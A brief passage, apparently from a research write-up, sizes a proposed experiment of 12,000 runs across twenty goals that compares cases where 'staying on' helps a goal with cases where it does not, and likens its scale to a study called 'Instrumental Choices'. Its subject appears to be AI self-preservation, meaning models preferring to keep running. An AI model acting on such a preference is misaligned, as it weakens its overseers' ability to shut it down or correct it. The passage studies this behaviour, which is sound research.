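Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Testing twenty goals, with 300 runs per goal when staying on helps and another 300 when it doesn't, would take 12,000 runs, about seven times as many as in *Instrumental Choices*.
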